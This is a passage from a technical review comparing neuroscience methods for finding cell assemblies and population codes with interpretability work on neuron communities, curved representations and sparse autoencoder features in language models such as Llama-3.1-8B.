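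The bound assumes independent time bins, but a calcium signal fades slowly. In the simulations, the signal took a second to fall by half, and the researchers sampled it every half-second for an hour. Each sample therefore repeated much of the previous one, so the 7,200 samples estimated a correlation only about as well as 2,400 independent ones would. For 469 neurons, the formula gives a bound of 1.58 with 7,200 samples and about 2.1 with 2,400. Noise between these two bounds would look like extra assemblies. A circular shift avoids this problem because it preserves each neuron's slow signal. A further test on each component's weights also removed most of the false assemblies when combined with ICA.

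Mölter and colleagues then applied all eight algorithms to a recording of 160 neurons in a zebrafish's optic tectum, a visual area, made while the fish saw spots in 11 positions. They expected to find 8 to 11 assemblies, based on the neurons' average responses to the spots.

| Algorithm | Assemblies found |
|---|---|
| Clustering of similar moments | 8 |
| PCA and ICA, circular shifts | 5 |
| PCA and ICA, Marchenko–Pastur bound and further test | 2 |
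| PCA and Promax, circular shifts | 5 |
| PCA and Promax, Marchenko–Pastur bound | 16 |
| Singular value decomposition of similar moments | 5 |
| Clustering of core patterns | 1 |
| Frequent item set mining | 27 |

The method that came closest finds assemblies by averaging similar moments. The researchers defined the right answer in a similar way, so their choice of standard may partly explain the method's success. The spread from 1 to 27 is more informative than which method came closest. The two versions of PCA and ICA did almost equally well on simulated data, but their results here differed by more than a factor of two.

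Calcium recordings can introduce another error, because researchers often infer the spikes first and then look for groups of neurons. *Decoding Neuronal Ensembles from Spatially-Referenced Calcium Traces* (2025) combines both steps in one statistical model. Across 50 simulated data sets, the model missed fewer spikes and recovered the groups more accurately than a two-stage method.

### Correlated firing without an assembly

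A statistically significant group may still have little to do with Hebb's mechanism. Two unconnected neurons can fire together because both receive input from a third, or from the same stimulus. Shared input can also produce larger patterns. Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2014), in *When do microcircuits produce beyond-pairwise correlations?*, studied how these patterns arise in a model of the retina in which common input generates all the correlations. If a shared input were strong enough to make seven cells spike at once, the group would pass a test based on surrogates even if the cells had no effect on one another.

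Rhythms that affect a whole region also synchronise cells. Russo and Durstewitz simulated two neurons that were independent except for a shared oscillation. Their method detected a connection at the timescale of the oscillation but not at finer ones. This is reasonable as long as the connection at the slower timescale is not taken as evidence of an assembly.

Changes in firing rate have a similar effect. Suppose two neurons each fire in 1% of bins while an animal rests and 9% while it runs, and the animal spends half its time in each state. Each neuron fires in 5% of bins on average, so if they were independent they would fire together in 25 of 10,000 bins. They actually do so in about 41, even though they are independent within each state. The resulting correlation of 0.034 is higher than the 0.02 that was usually enough for ten cells in the PCA example. *Cell assembly detection with frequent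 item set mining* (Borgelt, Picado and colleagues, 2012) also reports that false positives were more common in simulations when firing rates changed over time.

Bin width affects which spikes count as simultaneous. If one cell always fires 10 milliseconds after another, the two spikes fall in the same 25-millisecond bin 60% of the time, in the same 15-millisecond bin 33% of the time, and never in the same 10-millisecond bin. Wider bins capture more of these pairs, but they also group more unrelated spikes together and hide the order in which cells fire, so a reliable sequence can look like synchrony.

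Most of an assembly's members are probably missing from the recording. *Integration of rate and phase codes by hippocampal cell-assemblies supports flexible encoding* notes that recording more units would change the number and size of the assemblies found. If an assembly includes 1% of the cells in a region, a random sample of 100 cells has only an 8% chance of containing three or more members. Waydo and colleagues estimate that a concept cell responds to about 0.54% of things. At that rate, a sample of 100 cells would contain, on average, about half a cell that responds to any given person. Recordings of this size are therefore more likely to detect large assemblies, and they provide very little evidence about whether small ones are common.

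### What co-firing leaves open

Even if researchers could rule out these confounds, repeated joint firing would not distinguish an assembly from a population code. For example, 100 neurons might each prefer a different head direction, with the preferences spread evenly around a circle. Cells with similar preferences fire together, so their correlations produce several eigenvalues above the Marchenko–Pastur bound. A method that returns lists of members may then divide the circle into groups, although the code has no boundaries. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether activity passes smoothly from one group to the next or whether intermediate patterns are rare, as they should be if bounded groups switch on and off.

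Co-firing also doesn't show that the group acts as a unit. Hebb's theory requires the members to strengthen one another's activity through their connections, and a reader-based definition requires some downstream neuron (the reader) to respond to their joint firing. A correlation matrix or a count of coincidences doesn't establish either condition.

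## Finding groups of neurons in language models

Researchers can look for assemblies more easily in language models than in brains, because they can record every neuron, repeat any input exactly, and switch off any group of neurons to see how the output changes. They still have to decide which neurons belong together, and joint firing is only one possible criterion.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) groups MLP neurons by their joint influence on the model's next prediction. This method is the closest artificial counterpart to assembly detection because it looks for recurring groups without specifying what they should do. Earlier studies, such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026), mostly built circuits from neurons for tasks chosen in advance.

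### From influential neurons to communities

Shilov and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers and 14,336 MLP neurons in each. They ran it on ten million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron's influence on the prediction of the next token:

```
influence = | h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |
```

Here `h` is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and `p(ŷ)` is the model's probability for the most likely next token. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in `h`, so the product estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. A very active neuron scores close to zero if the prediction is insensitive to it. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt.

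They then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together in these lists. The average neuron is in its layer's top five on about 3,500 of the ten million prompts, so two average neurons in different layers should appear together about once by chance. The researchers converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above the count expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies. They linked pairs with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five joint appearances. Two average neurons need about ten joint appearances to reach a z-score of 8 by the usual formula.

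Finally, the Leiden algorithm divided the resulting network into *communities*, groups of neurons with strong links to one another. The algorithm favours merging two groups only if the average link between their members, counting missing links as zero, exceeds a resolution setting, γ. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

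### Testing necessity and sufficiency

Each community was only a candidate until it passed three tests on prompts from a separate set of ten million. The tests use the KL divergence, which is zero if an intervention leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to about 82%, and 0.7 means that it fell to about 50%. For a chosen set of layers, the tests are:

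- *Necessity.* Setting the community's neurons to zero must produce a divergence of at least 0.7.
- *Layer necessity.* Setting all MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, must also produce a divergence of at least 0.7.
- *Sufficiency.* Setting all MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the community and the always-on ones, must produce a divergence of at most 0.2.

Without the second test, any group could look sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction.

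One community makes the model predict words that begin with a vowel after "an". The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of those prompts ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues then intervened on six of the community's neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, on 8,000 other prompts ending in "an".

| MLP neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
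|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six randomly chosen neurons usually had almost no effect. Removing the community did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in those layers, presumably because some of the neurons left in place make the wrong words more likely. Removing the community made little difference in common expressions such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" without it.

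### How much the communities explain

Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, of at least four layers on 8.7%, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Communities of 16 or fewer neurons were enough for 6.7% of prompts.

Here, "explained" means only that one community passed all three tests in the same set of layers while attention and every other layer worked normally. The "an" neurons make words that begin with a vowel more likely, but the rest of the model still has to determine whether the word is "essential" or "apple". The result therefore accounts only for what certain MLP layers add to a prediction.

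Some communities could also pass by chance, since there are thousands of them and many sets of layers to try. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, preserving each community's size and layers. In an experiment with one million discovery prompts, the shuffled communities explained 2.9% of test prompts, compared with 9.9% for the originals. A single neuron can sometimes account for most of a community's effect, which may be why the shuffled communities passed as often as they did.

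Most of the communities have simple functions. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function, assigning 42% to common phrases, such as "each other", and 20% to suppressing a particular word. Only 3% concerned grammar, but these covered 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. Retrieval and computation accounted for 3% of those prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate.

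Failing to find small groups for the other 90% of prompts doesn't show that the model usually works without them. The search may have had too few examples of a behaviour, or the influence score may have missed the relevant neurons. The search also covered only the last token, so it could not find a group that reads a number at one position and adds it at another. In some cases, no tested set of layers may have mattered enough to leave anything to explain.

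However, some computations probably do need many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, even though the share of neurons fell from 38% to 21.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with community sizes, because they cover all layers at once and come from ranking neurons by activity. But they make it unlikely that a better search would explain every prediction in full with 128 neurons.

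### Joint influence and joint activity

Shilov and colleagues also repeated the search with other ways of scoring neurons. When they ranked neurons by activity alone, the resulting communities explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities. The shuffled communities had an advantage, however, because they consisted of neurons that the original search had already selected for their influence. The result is strong evidence that influence is a better guide than activity to groups that control the output, but weaker evidence against co-firing in general, because the tests measure influence on the output.

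Grouping neurons by joint influence removes one common confound. If two neurons both respond to the word "France" but only one affects the next token, they would be grouped by joint activity but not by joint influence. Language models also avoid several problems with brain recordings, since there are no time bins to choose, no unrecorded neurons, and no slow changes in an animal's state.

Shared input can still lead to errors in the method's groupings. Two neurons may both raise the probability of "Paris" by separate routes, without either affecting the other. They would not count as an assembly on that basis under Hebb's theory, but they might under a definition based on readers, because they jointly affect the output. Two neurons may also matter on the same prompts for different reasons. For example, one may complete LaTeX commands while the other makes mathematical vocabulary more likely.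 The causal tests do not necessarily exclude such a neuron, because if five members of a community are necessary and sufficient, adding a sixth that does nothing leaves both results unchanged. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for the group as a whole than for its exact list of members.

Popular neurons remain a problem despite the z-scores. At a resolution of 256, two average neurons with a typical link would be influential together on about 280 prompts, compared with one by chance. Two neurons that are each influential on 10% of prompts would be influential together on 100,000 prompts by chance, and could reach the same z-score with fewer than 200,000. The same resolution therefore requires a much more specific relationship between rare neurons than between popular ones. The researchers also left the always-on neurons in during the division into communities and removed them only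 afterwards.

The choice of resolution affects which groups appear. The best single setting explained 5.7% of prompts and all six together explained 10.3%, so no one setting recovered all the useful groups. Trying 14 settings raised the total only to 10.4%. The coverage is therefore stable, but we cannot identify a single definitive list of communities from these data. At each resolution, the Leiden algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one community. If a neuron serves two mechanisms, the algorithm must either omit it from one or merge the two. Pooling the resolutions allows some kinds of overlap, but not all. Methods for finding cell assemblies have similar trouble with cells that belong to several groups.

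Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, instead grouped "neurons" by joint activity, applying independent component analysis (ICA) to MLP outputs much as neuroscientists apply it to brain scans. Masking certain groups, which typically contained less than 2% of the "neurons", seriously harmed performance. But these "neurons" are coordinates of the MLP's output, not of its hidden layer. The method could therefore pick out the residual stream's outlier coordinates as a recurring and important group, even if they had no joint role in processing the text. The groups also recurred less reliably in the larger models. Many of the groups found in GPT-2's activity on individual texts matched one of ten templates, but very few of those found in ChatGLM3-6B's did.

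### Redundant voters

Shilov and colleagues studied how the six members of a community work together. On 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests, they switched off all other MLP neurons in the six "an" layers, except the always-on ones, and tried all 64 on/off combinations of the members.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except the layer 14 neuron | 0.06–0.07 |
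| All except the layer 5 and layer 14 neurons | 0.65 |
| Layer 5 and layer 14 neurons only | 0.07 |
| Layer 5 and layer 12 neurons only | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 neuron only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the community's effect by itself, yet removing it, or any one of the other five neurons, from the full community makes almost no difference. Anyone who ablated these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting*, because the members contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. Hebb expected similar redundancy in cell assemblies.

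One community, which copies a name from earlier in the prompt, is less robust. Removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Shilov and colleagues expect some communities to be circuits whose neurons carry out successive steps, and others to repeatedly strengthen one or two directions across layers. In the latter case, the directions may be simpler units than the list of neurons that write to them.

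### Modules of co-active SAE features

Researchers can group SAE features the way they group neurons. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, took the five most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B at each token of a prompt. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. After discarding features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set of features as a module.

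They found modules for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital city". When they switched off the China module and amplified the Nigeria module in a question about China's capital, the model answered "Abuja". Across ten countries and three kinds of fact, changing the country worked 96% of the time, changing the kind of fact 93%, and changing both 90%. Using only the most influential feature from each module lowered these rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. The modules worked less well for verbs, where changing the verb succeeded 48% of the time and changing the transformation, such as past tense or antonym, succeeded 23% of the time.

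The interventions are better evidence than the correlations. If two features are active only on the word "China", their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The residual stream also carries information from one layer to the next, so a module may partly be the same direction found by a separate SAE in each layer. Deng and colleagues chose the modules for each concept and relation by hand, and in two of the three tasks they combined several.

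*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the Leiden algorithm to group features that carry information about whether other features are active into 814 clusters. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) groups features by how often they share a role in circuits, which is closer to grouping by influence.

### The 28 addition neurons

A search that starts from a known task can describe a group in much more detail. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

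To locate this mechanism, Feucht and colleagues looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the result. When they copied the activity along these directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 (0.2% of the layer) whose output vectors lay largely within this set of directions. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition and from 81% to 37% on months. When they instead set every other MLP neuron in the layer to zero, accuracy was 86% on addition and 78% on months. Most of this loss on addition came from sums of two large numbers, so they probably missed some neurons.

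The influence score of Shilov and colleagues placed 17 of the 28 neurons that matter for addition in the layer's top 40, and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays. Their unsupervised search also found an addition community, but with only eight neurons in layers 18 and 19.

The 28 neurons form six clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, meaning that each cluster's activity repeats whenever the sum increases by its period. Each cluster represents the sum as an angle on a circle. For 18 + 4 = 22, the cluster with period 10 points two-tenths of the way round its circle, the cluster with period 5 points two-fifths of the way round, and the cluster with period 2 indicates an even number. The clusters provide different information about the sum more than they duplicate each other. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, some probability moved to neighbouring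 answers that were odd instead of even, or even instead of odd.

Each neuron in a cluster contributes a vector in its own direction, scaled by its activity, and the sum of these vectors gives the angle, much like the population vector in neuroscience. A small group of neurons can therefore still represent a quantity by a population code.

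## Population codes and curved representations

Some neuroscientists see population codes as a reason to stop looking for units made up of particular neurons. They treat the unit as the pattern of activity across a whole population. They describe these patterns geometrically, by which ones occur, how far apart they are and what shape they form together.

### The population vector

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction. They recorded 282 single neurons in the motor cortex. In 224 of them (79%), the firing rate followed a cosine:

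```
rate = b + k · cos(angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction)
```

Here `b` is the cell's baseline firing rate and `k` is the largest increase that movement direction can add to it. This tuning is very broad, since a movement 60 degrees from the cell's preferred direction still produces half of that increase. The researchers saw no cells that responded only to one or two neighbouring directions.

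The *population vector* combines these vague signals by adding one arrow per cell. Each arrow lies along the cell's preferred direction, and its length equals the cell's change in firing rate from baseline. Suppose four neurons have preferred directions in a plane, a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a `k` of 10, and the monkey moves at 30 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change | Contribution (x, y) |
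|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| Sum | | | (17.3, 10.0) |

The sum points at exactly 30 degrees, although no cell prefers that direction. The 90-degree cell alone could not identify the direction, because it fires equally fast for movements at 30 and 150 degrees. With the 224 real cells, the movement direction generally fell within a 95% confidence cone around the population vector.

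A large population also tolerates damage. Losing the first of the four cells would shift the estimate from 30 to 49 degrees, but losing one of 100 evenly spread cells would shift it by at most about 0.6 degrees. Hebb wanted the same robustness from an assembly, but a population code provides it without a boundary between members and non-members.

The population vector still depends on single neurons, since computing it requires knowing each cell's preferred direction. It is also closely related to the directions that interpretability researchers use. Its horizontal part is a weighted sum of the four changes in firing rate, and the weights, 1, 0, −1 and 0, define a direction in activation space. The weights for the vertical part define a second direction. As the direction of movement turns through 360 degrees, the four firing rates trace a circle in the plane of these two directions.

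In *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989), a monkey learned to move its arm in a direction 90 degrees counterclockwise from a light. Before the arm moved, the population vector turned gradually from the direction of the light to that of the movement, at about 732 degrees per second, so the turn took roughly 120 milliseconds. A continuous code, in which activity passes through the intermediate patterns, would be expected to produce this rotation. But averaging across trials could also produce it if the activity jumped from one direction to the other at a different moment on each trial.

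### State spaces and manifolds

*The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) sets out the general version of this approach. It describes a *state space* with one axis for each neuron, which interpretability researchers call activation space. The population's activity at any moment is a point in this space, and its activity over time is a path. Because neurons' activities are correlated, the points occupy only a small part of the space, called the manifold. Ebitz and Hayden warn that neuroscientists use "manifold" both for every state a population could produce and for the states they observed in one task, so a manifold measured in one task may not hold in another.

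A manifold can bend through more dimensions than the quantity it represents has. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) gives simple cases: an interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and a rectangle becomes a sheet, any of which may twist. A real example comes from recordings of hundreds of grid cells, described in an article in The Transmitter. The cells' activity mostly filled about six linear dimensions but lay on a two-dimensional surface, a torus, shaped like a doughnut's skin. The surface is a torus because grid cells fire at regularly spaced places, so the population returns to the same state whenever the animal moves one grid spacing in either of two directions. Joining the opposite edges of one repeating tile gives a torus.

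The most persuasive argument for the population view comes from *nullspaces*, the directions in which activity can change without affecting a particular downstream target. According to Ebitz and Hayden, researchers introduced the term for activity in the motor cortex that has no effect on the muscles and probably helps to prepare movements. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one rate rises by 5 and the other falls by 5, the muscle receives the same input. The two neurons can therefore prepare a movement by changing in opposite directions, and start it by rising together. Neither cell is a "preparation neuron", since both help to prepare the movement and to start it, and only the direction of the change distinguishes the two functions.

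Ebitz and Hayden describe work on the inferotemporal cortex in which the direction of the activity vector encoded an object's identity and the vector's length predicted how well the object would be remembered.

Many brain regions carry information about the value of an option, but this could be a by-product of making the choice. The neural representation of evidence for a decision may also lie along a curve instead of a straight line, and nobody knows whether the curvature helps downstream neurons read it or merely reflects limits on firing rates.

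### What geometry can hide

Rotating the state space preserves every distance between states, but it can turn neurons that each respond to one factor into neurons that each respond to several. An analysis that uses only those distances therefore cannot tell whether a population encodes two factors in separate neurons. If the brain's constraints favour particular axes, as Whittington and Dorrell argue, such an analysis discards evidence about the mechanism.

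Whittington and Dorrell give the example of grid cells and place cells, whose activity looks alike when plotted along its first few principal components. In their view, though, place cells are for memory, and grid cells are for learning spatial structure that carries over to new environments.

Whittington and Dorrell admit that this example is "slightly a straw man", because place cells change their preferred locations between environments, so comparing environments would make the plots differ. Recordings during sleep would also distinguish grid cells from place cells. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) reports that pairs of grid cells that fire together, or at opposite times, while an animal explores keep that relationship when it sleeps, whereas pairs of place cells do not. The objection is therefore strong against a single projection from a single task, but much weaker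 against population analysis in general.

Knowing the precise shape of population activity may not reveal the mechanism that produces it. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* found the torus in every environment tested, awake and asleep. A torus can arise in a network whose cells maintain the pattern through their connections to each other, or in one that inherits the pattern from its inputs. The torus alone does not distinguish between these mechanisms, but its persistence when sensory input changes helps distinguish them. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, a simulated network with one-dimensional internal connections also produced a torus, so the shape of the activity need not match the shape of the connections.

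Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, investigated the problem by deliberately changing a network's internal organisation. They trained small image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits. In some, an extra training loss pulled together the responses of neurons that preferred the same digit, so that the hidden layer split into groups of digit specialists. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They trained 20 networks of each kind and compared them using standard measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distances between a network's responses to every pair of images and correlates them with the same distances in another network. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares patterns of similarity in a related way, and Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that best matches one set of responses to the other.

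They also treated each neuron as a point, placed according to its responses to all the images, and compared the shapes of the resulting clouds of points.

| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Shape of the cloud of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the three standard measures differed significantly. The low score in the last row is expected, because the extra loss acts directly on how the neurons cluster. The networks' connections are better evidence that they work differently. In the second convolutional layer, an index of how strongly neurons with the same preferred digit connect to one another rose from 0.28 to 0.50. The clustered networks were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images (28% against 32%).

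Recordings from mice showed a similar problem. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons in the retina or the primary visual cortex reproduced the whole population's scores almost perfectly, and for RSA and CKA even a random 5% did. In one visual-cortex dataset, however, the accuracy of a simple classifier was 0.80 for neurons spread across the cloud and 0.20 for neurons from a few neighbourhoods.

The cloud of neurons is also evidence about whether neurons fall into discrete groups. In the retina it splits into clusters that match known cell types, while in the mouse's primary visual cortex it forms a continuum. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) points out that separable readouts can still emerge from a continuum of neurons with mixed selectivity.

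### Curves in a language model

Interpretability researchers mostly began from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction and adds the directions of the concepts present. In 2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, challenged this hypothesis by reporting that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Moving a model's activity around a circle predictably changed the model's answers to questions about dates.

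In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more such shapes in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts that varied one quantity at a time, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and plotted the principal components. In 420 prompts that gave a time on a named day, the days formed a loop. About 900 colour codes formed a curved bowl, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. Temperatures from 150 prompts formed a line, as did people's ages, and years formed a helix.

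They then tested whether the model uses these shapes. For temperature, they divided the prompts into bins, averaged the model's activity in each, and moved the activity in small steps from one average to the next. As it moved, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly. Colours and days gave similar results.

The route matters when the manifold is curved. If the seven days sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day lies. A path through Tuesday and Wednesday stays at least 0.90 away from the centre, even if each step is straight. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared both kinds of path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Goodfire (2026), the interpretability company behind both studies, reports that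 steering along the curve changed behaviour more cleanly than conventional steering along a straight line.

To accommodate curves, Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear hypothesis to an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

```
x = Σ_{i in S} m_i,   with each m_i a point on manifold M_i
```

The set `S` contains the few concepts present in an input. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, the formula would add a point on the loop of days to a point on the temperature curve. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, each `m_i` is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength, and the formula reduces to the linear hypothesis.

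Bhalla and colleagues use this as a working model and do not claim that it holds for networks. The addition fails in at least one case. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. Adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread did not produce the activity seen when both changed, possibly because the two interact.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

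A sparse autoencoder builds everything from directions, so it is unclear how it will handle a curve. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several possibilities.

- *Capture.* A small, fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold, and their directions span the flat space that contains it.
- *Tiling.* Each feature responds to one region of the manifold, much as each place cell responds to one part of a room. In the cleanest form, *shattering*, the regions hardly overlap.
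- *Dilution.* Many partly redundant features overlap, several are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

The circle of days of the week shows how different codes can reconstruct the same data. One dictionary can have two perpendicular directions that span the plane, with activations of cos θ and sin θ for a day at angle θ. Another can have a direction for each day, spaced 51.4 degrees apart, and reconstruct points between days by combining the two nearest directions.

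| Position | Two perpendicular directions | L1 penalty | Seven day directions | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 0 | 1.00 | Monday 1 | 1.00 |
| Halfway to Tuesday | 0.90, 0.43 | 1.33 | Monday 0.55, Tuesday 0.55 | 1.11 |
| Tuesday | 0.62, 0.78 | 1.41 | Tuesday 1 | 1.00 |

Both codes represent the circle exactly. Averaged around the circle, the usual sparsity penalty is 1.27 for the perpendicular directions and 1.07 for the day directions, so it favours tiling if the dictionary has room for it. The perpendicular code also needs negative activations for most of the circle, which a ReLU does not allow. To use this code, the SAE would have to shift the circle with a constant offset or use pairs of opposite directions, such as those Nelson and colleagues describe.

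Tiling complicates steering with single features. Adding the Wednesday feature at full strength to the activity for Monday produces a sum that points exactly at Tuesday and is 25% too long. To reach Wednesday, one also has to switch Monday off. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with individual SAE features is often ineffective because it pushes the activity off the manifold in this way. They also think tiling helps explain why separately trained SAEs learn different features, since the same curve can be tiled in many ways.

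They prove that accurate reconstruction implies capture if the dictionary contains directions that exactly span the manifold's flat space and meets the coherence condition for unique sparse codes. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search for the best code, so a trained SAE may not capture the manifold even when its dictionary makes that possible.

### Capture in a benchmark and in Llama

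Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial data built from known manifolds. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and line segments, and placed the 48 manifolds at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training examples was the sum of points on four manifolds, plus a little noise. The SAEs had 512 features and could activate between 3 and 25 at a time. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, the researchers kept only as many features as the manifold has embedding dimensions (two for a circle, four for a torus) and checked how much of the manifold's variation those features reconstructed.

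Capture was best with about four active features. With fewer active features, unrelated manifolds shared them, and with many more, redundant features diluted each manifold. The optimum must still be a compromise, since four of these shapes together need ten or eleven dimensions on average. The benchmark is also easier than a language model in that its space has room for all 48 manifolds without superposition. Together they need only about 126 dimensions, but they still overlap because they are placed randomly.

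The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama's layer 19, using 500 million tokens and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers allowed more features, well past the number of dimensions a manifold occupies, which is the sign of dilution. On the days manifold, features tended to prefer particular days. On the years manifold, most SAEs had some features that activated every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Similarly, a grid cell's repeating response cannot identify a location by itself. According to *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021), the brain's code for location needs several scales to remove the ambiguity.

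A researcher who reads one feature at a time would therefore probably miss the curve. To regroup the features, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each was on or off and fitted an Ising model, the pairwise model that neuroscientists use for spikes. The features of a captured manifold should have positive couplings because they are active together. Those of a shattered manifold should have negative couplings because only one is active at a time. Those of a diluted manifold should have both, so the method groups features by coupling strength, regardless of sign.

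This avoids a weakness of grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did. In the circle example, the two perpendicular directions have a dot product of 0, and the Monday and Thursday directions have one of −0.90, although both directions in each pair belong to the same manifold. In a comparison using only three features from each of three known manifolds in Llama, the Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, separated the groups most clearly.

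The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole dictionary, along with an unfamiliar group that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard the procedure as a workaround, since features that respond to several things blur the couplings, and diluted manifolds do not form clean groups. Pairwise models have also failed to describe large populations of real neurons, so it is safer to use the couplings to propose groups than to describe how the features behave together.

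### When a direction is enough

Defenders of linear features accept that curved representations appear. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that a manifold should be recoverable from ordinary one-dimensional features, and reconstructs manifolds from the activations of small sets of SAE features, without using their directions. On this account, the curve comes from the way simple features vary together. Overlapping detectors for Monday, Tuesday and so on would produce a loop in a plot of principal components even if the model contained nothing else, so the loop is not evidence against one-dimensional features.

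*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds a reason why the features' directions can also form a circle. When a network compresses features that tend to occur together, such as the months, it can arrange them in an ordered ring, even though each feature is a single direction. The paper also reports possible exceptions, in which a direction represents a coordinate or a trigonometric value instead of the strength of a concept.

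Individual points on a curve are also easy to read out. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes that "Monday" remains linearly separable even if the days together form a curve. On the circle, the score along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest.

Representations may be curved so that linear readouts can identify individual values. If a model stored the numbers from 1 to 100 along one straight direction, a neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum could detect "more than 50" but never "exactly 50". Giving each number its own dimension would solve this but require 100 dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts characters, describes a compromise in the form of a rippled curve that occupies few dimensions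 but bends enough to keep nearby counts distinct. The paper treats discrete features and continuous manifolds as sometimes equivalent descriptions of the same mechanism.

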